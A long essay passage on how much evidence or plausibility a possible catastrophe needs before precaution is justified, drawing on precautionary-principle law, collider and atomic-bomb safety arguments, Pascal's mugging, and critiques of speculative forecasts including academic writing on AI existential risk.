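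The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise the world's seas by about 3.3 metres in the long run. Suppose someone suggests that the whole rise could happen within 50 years. If glaciologists show that such a rapid collapse fits everything they know about ice, Betz would call it a verified possibility. If they show that ice cannot break up or melt so quickly, they have falsified the suggestion. Until they do one or the other, it is an unverified possibility. "Verified" is slightly misleading, since it means only that the collapse could happen for all we know, not that it will.

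In *Varieties of Possibility*, Betz (2009) describes a dilemma between two policies that he names modal inductivism and modal falsificationism. An inductivist treats an outcome as possible only after someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know, while a falsificationist treats it as possible until someone has shown that it is inconsistent.

The choice of policy determines who has the burden of proof. Under the inductivist policy, people who warn of the rapid collapse have to do the glaciology, and a government may ignore them until they have finished, whereas the falsificationist policy gives that work to people who want to ignore the warning. The inductivist will miss some real hazards because nobody has had the time or money to study them, while the falsificationist will accumulate false alarms because ruling out a disaster may take years.

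Betz proposes that scientists report which outcomes they have verified, which they have ruled out and which they have not settled, instead of sorting them into just "possible" and "impossible". This is more honest, but a minister still has to decide what to do about the unsettled ones. Hopster usefully suggests that if the evidence is thin because research has only just begun, the right precaution may be more research. If the uncertainty comes from the nature of the system, more research is unlikely to help soon and the money should go elsewhere.

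Almost any prediction about a poorly understood system will be consistent with the few facts we have, so a possibility verified in Betz's sense, as consistent with what we know, may still not be plausible enough to justify precaution. A mechanism gives us a reason to expect the harm, beyond the fact that nothing we know rules it out.

A disaster in a computer simulation does not by itself show that the disaster is possible. Climate models, for example, contain simplifications that scientists know to be false, and a simulated disaster might result from them. Betz points out that we need an argument to show that a model can verify a possibility at all.

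### What courts and official bodies require

Judges have had to draw this line. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working. The manufacturer sued, and the EU's Court of First Instance decided the case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, in 2002.

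The court held that a government may not base a preventive measure on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. But it also held that the authorities did not have to wait for full proof of the danger, as long as the available data gave the risk adequate support. The court found that they did and upheld the ban, although the EU's own scientific advisers had seen no immediate risk.

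The World Trade Organization dealt with a similar question in 1998, after the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Its Appellate Body said that governments could not rely on the "theoretical uncertainty" that always remains because science cannot prove that a substance will never do harm. But it accepted that responsible governments act cautiously when lives may be at stake. The EU still lost because its general studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the residues people would eat in the meat.

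These cases came under different laws, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they show why each link in the chain needs evidence. The EU had some scientific support for the path from animal feed to human medicine. In the hormones case, it had a general mechanism for cancer but too little evidence about the link between treated cattle and the people who eat their meat.

In 2005, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science, COMEST, defined the precautionary principle as calling for action when human activities may lead to "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". According to *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station*, COMEST wants the grounds for concern to be "plausible or tenable" and says that the principle is not a demand for zero risk or a response to anxiety.

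The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, argues in "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002) that strong versions of it would forbid everything. Even he accepts that a "possible" risk must have some scientific plausibility before the principle applies. The court, the trade body, COMEST and Sunstein all exclude risks that are merely possible, but none requires the harm to have happened already or says exactly how much evidence is enough.

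### A mechanism for almost anything

Critics can object that an inventive person will find a mechanism for any disaster. For example, some people fear that 5G mobile networks damage people's health. Body tissue does absorb energy from radio waves and warm up, and strong enough waves can burn people. Someone could use these facts to build a plausible-sounding account of how phone masts could cause an epidemic.

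A mechanism has to produce the predicted harm on the predicted scale. A phone mast delivers far too little energy to burn the people around it, and a mechanism that works only at much higher doses is no evidence of harm at the actual dose. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter gave figures that other scientists could check and dispute.

Hopster uses the 5G case to defend the minimum threshold of evidence. A claim must meet this threshold before the severity of the harm can lower the evidence required, so a person who fears 5G cannot get around it by imagining more deaths. Likewise, opponents of proposals to cool the earth by reflecting sunlight must first show good grounds for expecting catastrophic side effects. If they can, Hopster thinks even limited evidence should be enough to hold the technology back.

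Long mechanisms are also weaker than they sound. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a 3% chance of running to the end:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

That may still be too high to ignore. But someone who accepts each step as "quite possible" can easily forget to multiply.

A harder problem arises when both options in a decision have a credible mechanism for causing harm. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* gives the example of greenhouse gas emissions. Failing to cut them will probably cause many deaths by the end of the century, but cutting them could bring economic changes that reduce many people's well-being. A rule that forbids every serious harm would forbid both choices. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that a minimum threshold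 does not remove the conflict if the precaution's harms also pass it.

Defenders of the view have to concede that, although a mechanism can show that a hazard deserves attention, people must still compare that hazard with the hazards of preventing it. Shue does so by limiting what prevention may cost, and Steel by requiring that a precaution not be worse than the hazard it is meant to prevent.

### Harms that came before their explanation

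The opposite objection is that requiring a mechanism would exclude real hazards. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a maternity clinic in Vienna, made staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution after handling corpses. The death rate among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because he could not convincingly explain how tiny traces from a corpse could cause a fever. The germ theory of disease, which explained this, gained acceptance only decades later.

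A more recent example is thalidomide, which manufacturers withdrew from most markets in 1961 and 1962 after doctors noticed that women who took it during pregnancy were having babies with malformed limbs. Biologists did not identify the main protein it acts on until 2010, so a regulator who waited for the mechanism would have left the drug on sale for almost fifty years.

These cases do not refute Shue's conditions, because he offers them as sufficient for action, not necessary. When a hazard already has victims, a strong enough pattern among them can justify action before anyone understands the cause. Semmelweis and the thalidomide doctors had that kind of evidence. People who warn of an unprecedented catastrophe lack it, so they depend much more on identifying a mechanism.

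Hopster counts a solid understanding of the mechanism as one ground for thinking that an outcome is a real possibility. Other grounds are independent lines of evidence that agree, the level and quality of expert consensus, historical precedents, and reasons to expect surprises from the system. Scientists can weigh these together, and a hazard that is weak on one ground may be strong on another.

Surprises deserve more weight than they usually get. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone, and they expected the ozone layer to thin gradually. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but the damage was faster and more severe than their theory implied, because the theory left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

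Some hazards will have neither victims nor a known mechanism, and no version of this view can identify them. Hansson's marks may help a government decide where to look. Beyond that, it can only pay for research and keep some general ability to respond to emergencies.

### How much doubt a mechanism can survive

Scientists are often unsure whether they have understood a mechanism correctly. Suppose a climate model gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but scientists think there is only a 50% chance that the model is reliable. Hopster would multiply the two figures to get 9%, then ask whether that passes the minimum threshold.

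The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson had objected that multiplying gives a lower result, and so a weaker case for precaution, the less scientists trust their model, although ignorance ought to make us more careful. Hopster answers that Carter and Peterson have let the feared outcome change. If scientists doubt a forecast that the North Sea will rise by at most 1 metre this century, they have a reason to prepare for a larger rise. But if they have already accounted for those doubts and settled on 2 metres as the realistic worst case, further doubts about the evidence for 2 metres make that particular rise less credible.

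Hopster's distinction is sound, but multiplying leaves something out. The ice sheet could also collapse if the model is unreliable. Suppose the chance of that is 10%, judging from other evidence such as what ice sheets did in past warm periods. The total is then higher than 9%:

(0.5 × 18%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 14%

How much discrediting one mechanism lowers the probability of a catastrophe therefore depends on the rest of the evidence, and finding a flaw in the model is not enough to show that the ice is safe.

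Sometimes scientists can give only a wide range for a risk's probability, such as 0.001% to 10%. Hopster advises planning for the top of the range if the whole range is realistic on scientific grounds. But people who know less tend to give wider ranges, so they would end up planning for a higher figure. Hopster tries to prevent this by asking how solid the evidence for the top figure is, which is a matter of judgement.

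He also accepts that the threshold is vague, though some cases fall clearly on either side. Regulators sometimes ignore a hazard if it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing any given person. This sensibly avoids wasted effort when the hazard could kill only a few people. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and few regulators would dismiss a product expected to kill that many.

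## The view that higher stakes lower the bar

A third view is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. A regulator who would act on 8,000 expected deaths, even with only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will die, has accepted the main idea of this view. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) offers the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for it and hopes that people will remember the phrase as easily as "correlation is not causation".

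Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Cold weather had stiffened the O-ring seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

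NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were about right. The case is a good reason to listen to experts, but it is less useful for deciding how to treat very unlikely dangers, because 1 in 100 is not a tiny risk and the engineers knew how the seals would fail.

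Price applies the slogan to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives". He objects that the warnings had come from leading AI researchers, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with the confidence that such high stakes require. He doesn't claim that the warnings are correct. He also sees no reason why people can't work on present and future risks together.

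Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can justify a probability for the disaster. Price answers that probabilities in risk management are often rough and contested, and that people still have to use them when doing nothing is itself a choice.

### Where the bar should be

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would certainly prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when:

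p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a $50 million precaution would prevent a disease outbreak that would do $1 billion of damage, it is worth buying if the chance of the outbreak is more than 5%. If the outbreak would do $10 trillion of damage, the bar falls to 5 in a million. Most precautions only reduce a risk, and if this one halved the probability of the outbreak instead of preventing it, the outbreak would have to be twice as likely to justify buying it.

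The bar also depends on the proposed response, so the same threat can be likely enough to justify a study but not a shutdown. If preventing the $10 trillion outbreak requires a $100 billion shutdown, the shutdown is worth its cost only if the outbreak's probability exceeds 1%. If a $500,000 study would show how to prevent the outbreak at little further cost, a probability of 1 in 20 million is enough.

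Price's slogan doesn't distinguish between these decisions. His case against *Nature* is strong because discussing a risk takes very little effort. He is less convincing when he suggests a limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit for a technology that could threaten the species. But the comparison leaves out what people would have to give up to get the risk that low.

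Hopster accepts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can deal with unlikely catastrophes when their probabilities are known. When the probabilities are very uncertain, an analyst must either put in a number that looks more precise than it is or leave the catastrophe out. Hopster prefers the precautionary principle then because it makes people debate how much evidence and how much harm should count.

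### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Scientists sometimes publish a probability of disaster that is much smaller than the chance that they have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

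P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen. Then:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

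The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model estimated that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying.

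Ord and colleagues also separate mistakes in calculation from mistakes in the theory or the model. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin calculated correctly when he estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the earth from inside.

These error rates come from very different kinds of work, and most of the errors probably didn't change the main conclusion. The formula allows for that through P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, but this is the number we know least about. If we lower it from one in a thousand to one in a million, the total falls to about two in a billion, twice the official figure. So we can't use the formula to determine how large the risk is, but it does show that a one-in-a-billion estimate needs support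 from outside the report, such as a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first.

Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Setting fire to the air

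Physicists have tried to rule out several disasters that sound like science fiction. During the Second World War, some working on the atomic bomb worried that it might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Their calculations indicated that it could not, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in 1946.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. The main fuel would be nitrogen, whose nuclei release energy when they react with each other. Nobody had measured how readily they react, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated it by assuming that any two nuclei that touched at high enough energies would react. They then worked out how much energy the hot electrons in the air would radiate away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it would escape.

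The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and in a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy in collisions with light, which would put out the reaction.

According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) finds the argument convincing, but notes that the original paper left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. The original paper also called for more work because its argument was complex and lacked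 a good experimental basis.

In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, would have stopped the tests if calculations had put the chance of catastrophe above three in a million, but they put it slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

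If the figure had been real, it would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. The war was killing more people than that on an average day, so Compton's limit could look reasonable to someone who thought the bomb would end the war sooner. But that estimate counts only people already alive, and a burning atmosphere would also have prevented every later generation from being born.

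Bomb physicists sometimes got their predictions badly wrong. The Castle Bravo test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The 1946 calculation guarded against some errors by exaggerating the reactivity of nitrogen, but this would not have helped if the physicists had overlooked a different reaction.

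### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the fear that the collider would make black holes, then added that it might produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that his remarks set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate.

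Ordinary nuclei contain up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain many strange quarks, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet (a small lump of strange matter) would attract ordinary nuclei, which are positively charged, and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the earth.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, conclude that this would require four things to be true, and give reasons to doubt each of them:

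- Strange matter would have to be stable without the enormous pressure found inside neutron stars. Astronomers and physicists have searched hard for stable strange matter and found none.
- Very small lumps would have to last long enough to do damage, but surface effects should make small lumps unstable.
- The collider would have to produce such a lump. Theory suggests that lower-energy colliders would do this more easily, and *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that searches at two of them found no strangelets.
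- The lump would have to be negative. Strange quarks are heavier than the others, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make it positive, and a positive lump would repel nuclei.

Similar collisions have also occurred in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei. Over the Moon's lifetime, these nuclei have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven machine, while RHIC's planners expected only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If the collisions on the Moon had made dangerous strangelets that came to rest there, the Moon would no longer exist.

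The comparison is imperfect. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, whereas one made in a collider could be almost at rest. Another group of physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Some of these collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. The group concluded that the risk from running RHIC for ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

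Even this bound fails if strangelets last long enough to destroy the earth but decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues reply that the special assumptions needed to escape the bounds don't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and that basic physics rules one out anyway.

RHIC had been running for about five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another flaw in its safety case. Only people on surviving planets can look back at the record, and the case had ignored this observer selection effect, which also complicates estimates of natural extinction. Their corrected estimate put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The collider still looked safe, but the correction showed that experts can miss a gap in an important safety argument.

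### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines the fear that the Large Hadron Collider could make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the earth. The collider could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. Most physicists consider such dimensions possible but somewhat unlikely.

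Any such black hole should evaporate in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes evaporate, and physicists have since derived the result in several other ways. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless ask what would happen if all these derivations were wrong.

Cosmic rays would then make stable black holes too, and many would start with an electric charge. Charged particles lose energy as they pass through matter, so the earth would stop the lighter black holes and the sun would stop the heavier ones. Both bodies have survived for billions of years, which rules out danger from charged black holes.

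If the black holes instead lost their charge but still didn't evaporate, which no known consistent theory allows, the earth's survival would no longer be reassuring. Neutral black holes from cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet, while a few from the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

Giddings and Mangano therefore calculate how fast a trapped black hole could grow, using the assumptions that make it grow fastest. The answer depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the sun's natural lifetime to do serious damage. If it is greater, the earth might last only tens of thousands of years in some versions of the theory.

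But white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, would stop even fast neutral black holes. In those versions, cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs within thousands of years, yet astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments overlap and leave no dangerous case.

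Ord and colleagues admired this method because each step covers the possibility that the previous one is wrong, but they thought the safety report should not settle the question. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster through a flawed argument must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantive argument, though they allowed that someone might provide one.

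One such argument is that even if the calculations about white dwarfs were wrong, disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that don't evaporate, and a way for them to lose their charge. Someone who knew very little physics might give each of these a one-in-ten chance, given the ones before it, which would put all three together at 0.1%. That is only just within the limit, and the one-in-ten figures are guesses, so Ord and colleagues were right that further checks were worth making.

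The LHC has collided protons at high energy since 2010, and its detectors have found no microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano's study took nine months, a tiny sacrifice compared with abandoning the collider.

### How much risk is acceptable

Kent mainly criticizes what some physicists said about the bounds for RHIC. The first version of the Brookhaven review described bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The revised version dropped the phrase after Kent objected, and it offers no opinion about what risk is acceptable.

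Dar and his colleagues called their bound of 2 in 100 million "safe and stringent". With six billion people alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that nobody would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but insurers and safety regulators routinely make similar calculations.

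The group also said that the bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each had a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the earth, the chance of disaster over the whole period would be about 63%.

Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. The figure of 120 expected deaths is therefore a reason to consider the bound too weak to be reassuring, but it is not a forecast.

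For comparison, Kent looks at British policy on nuclear waste, which calls for reducing the risk of serious harm until it is below one in a million a year. Such an accident might typically kill about five people. Killing six billion is more than a billion times worse, so consistency would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations might lower the limit to 10⁻²².

Some physicists proposed a much easier "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid impact, which has a probability of roughly one in a billion a year. Kent rejects this because an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. A company that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't reasonably defend itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

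Kent is right that 120 expected deaths are not negligible, but no safety argument could show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. If there is even one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion. Kent accepts that benefits, including the small chance that basic research will save many lives, might justify a less strict limit. More practically, he proposes that people should agree on acceptable limits before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should help check whether it meets them.

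### Pascal's mugging

If the bar keeps falling as the stakes rise, anyone can clear it by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You don't believe the stranger, but if you give the threat even a tiny probability, the expected deaths seem to outweigh the five dollars.

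In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger offers to use magic to give the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, and he hands over the wallet.

The philosopher Peter Baumann replied that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promise grows. This helps because a liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one. But *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the probability depends mainly on whether the mugger can do magic, and if he can, a larger number of days may be no harder to provide.

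Price replies that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, so they can dismiss the mugger's claim. He also argues that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He cites a 2021 survey, but its respondents already worked on long-term AI risk and were probably more worried than most people. Their answers were also judgements, which Narayanan and Kapoor would say a sceptic has no reason to accept.

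Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that their method would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This is Hansson's test of alternative effects, and it applies to the mugger too, because for all Pascal knows, some other magician will punish him for giving in.

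Hopster's answer is the minimum threshold. A threat must pass it before greater harm can lower the evidence required, under his rule of "inverse linkage". The rule also assumes that the proposed precaution stays the same. This fits the formula p > C / L, because a less burdensome precaution (a smaller C) would lower the bar by itself.

A threshold stops the mugger, but if it is a fixed probability such as one in a million, a government could approve a thousand separate experiments, each with a one-in-two-million chance of ending the world, for a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. A better threshold would require some evidence that favours this particular harm over its opposite. Strangelets met that standard well enough to justify a review because physicists had a mechanism they could check, but the mugger's threat doesn't meet it.

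*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a case that is harder to dismiss because it involves no magic. The mugger asks only for a pint of beer, and he argues from plausible facts about the long-term future that an everyday action has some minute chance of affecting the fate of humanity. But buying the beer could as easily make the future worse as better, and unless the mugger can show which is more likely, the effects cancel out.

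An argument that relies on a tiny probability is not always a Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum page compares work on preventing extinction with voting, which people consider sensible even though one vote almost never decides an election. Voters know how their votes could matter and can estimate how often elections are close.

### Doubts about a probability

The argument-failure formula also helps with a puzzle that Carter and Peterson raised in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*. If we multiply a disaster's probability by our confidence in the model behind it, more doubt about the model makes the threat less likely to pass the minimum threshold, even though such doubt seems to call for more caution. But if we don't combine the two numbers, we have no clear rule for deciding whether the threat passes.

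Hopster's solution is to multiply, but only with the feared outcome fixed at the realistic worst case.

Colliders are a good test of this solution, because the outcome is already fixed and could hardly be worse than the destruction of the earth. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, and we are only 50% confident in its argument. Multiplying gives one in two billion, so a less reliable safety report would make the collider look safer, which is absurd. If we keep the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster when the argument fails, the full formula gives:

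(0.5 × 0.000000001) + (0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0005

That is 1 in 2,000, or 500,000 times the official figure. Here Carter and Peterson's intuition is correct, even though the outcome hasn't changed.

Doubting an argument should move us towards whatever we would believe without it. Doubts about the West Antarctic model lowered the estimate because the other evidence suggested a smaller risk. The collider report gives a much lower probability than we would estimate without it, so doubts about it raise the estimate. Hopster's multiplication is a fair approximation when the doubted evidence is almost the only reason to expect the harm, but it fails when that evidence is our main reason for thinking the risk is low.

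## The view that the story and its tellers must be examined first

Some critics think people often decide a catastrophe is plausible before weighing any evidence for it. A good story makes the danger easy to picture, famous people repeat the story, and companies or campaigners may gain if others believe it. These critics want to know how a prediction came to sound credible before they discuss its mechanism or its stakes.

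### When the "if" disappears

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, makes the case in *If and Then* (2007) with examples from nanotechnology. He noticed that people would start with a technology that might be possible one day, discuss its consequences, and end up treating the technology as if it were on its way. For example, it is harmless to say that if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. But this can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, even though nobody has shown that the research will work.

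The philosopher Rebecca Roache noted in a 2008 reply that Nordmann doesn't attribute that last claim to anyone. But he does have real examples, including one from the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. In 2002, paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute, and four years later they had reached 40 bits, or about five letters. According to the minutes, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann thinks this sounded reasonable only because computer chips had improved exponentially for decades, which is no evidence about brain implants.

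Two data points are consistent with almost any forecast. Patients would have reached about 22 letters a minute by 2020 if they had gained the same number of bits every year, but would have passed a million bits if their speed had kept rising twentyfold every four years. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported an implant that turned a woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The workshop's forecast was therefore badly supported and too early, but not fanciful.

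Nordmann also criticizes Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years, because assuming that they were impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann takes this to mean that we should take anything seriously if we can't be sure that it is impossible. Read that way, it is one of Hansson's mere possibility arguments. But Bostrom was making the more modest point that anyone who plans for a 2050 without such machines is also making an assumption. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible", but few people would now.

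Nordmann's practical worry is that people waste scarce ethical concern on remote futures while ignoring technologies that already exist. He doesn't object to concern about global warming, because the public first became convinced that the trend was real and didn't have to assume any scientific breakthroughs.

Roache replied that worrying about speculation is a distraction, and that people should focus their concern where it will protect or produce the most value. A severe enough outcome can deserve preparation even if it is very unlikely. Ethicists who refused to discuss speculative cases would leave scientists without guidance and give up some of their most important work.

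Roache is right that a ban on speculation would prevent the first serious study of any unprecedented hazard. But her advice only works for someone who has an honest estimate of how likely the technology is to arrive, and Nordmann accuses people of skipping that step. If a technology has a 5% chance of arriving, and a 40% chance of causing a disaster if it does, the chance of disaster is 2%. Someone who forgets that the technology may never arrive will prepare for a 40% chance instead.

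In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip still held that people should consider the ethics of nanotechnology without speculating. Hansson argues in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that whether unrealistic cases are justified depends on their purpose. A philosopher may use an extreme case to test a moral principle that is supposed to hold even in extreme cases. Unrealistic cases are harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can draw attention away from urgent problems.

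### What 81 papers took for granted

Nordmann picked his own examples, but Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched systematically for the assumptions behind academic papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI, or AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 records, including 45 duplicates. After removing the duplicates, they kept 110 papers based on their abstracts, and 81 after reading them.

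At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a coding sheet. They asked how the paper defined AI and linked it to existential risk, and how it dealt with time, probability and plausibility. They also looked for the material, economic and political conditions that an out-of-control AI would depend on.

Many of the papers describe AI in human terms. They present it as a competitor that people can measure with the Turing test or games such as chess, and a considerable proportion define dangerous AI by inner states such as consciousness. Authors tend to assume, without showing how, that machines will reach these states. One paper holds that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality.

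Calculations of probabilities and dates are common, and Bareis and colleagues think these calculations make guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers discuss chips, investment, infrastructure or politics.

Some papers also assume that AI will improve at an accelerating rate. Bareis and colleagues criticize these growth models using one of the 81 papers, by the philosopher David Thorstad. He calls it an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will keep growing exponentially until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. He points out that hardware progress has slowed and that research is becoming less productive. This is the right kind of objection because it identifies evidence against the prediction.

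The review ends with a checklist for readers of such papers. Its questions include:

- Do the authors infer general ability from success at games and benchmarks?
- Do they switch from today's AI to a hypothetical human-level AI partway through?
- What would count as proof that such an AI had arrived and that people had lost control of it?
- Do they expect growth to be linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances?
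- Do they discuss ownership, infrastructure and regulation?
- Do they have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI?

Reviewing an argument's assumptions is useful, but it can show only that the argument is badly supported, not that its conclusion is false. For instance, a paper may wrongly assume that a dangerous machine must be conscious when its argument doesn't need that assumption, since chess programs beat people without wanting to win. Similarly, a paper that never mentions chips may leave out an important limit on AI, or the limit may turn out not to matter. Finding out requires studying the supply of chips.

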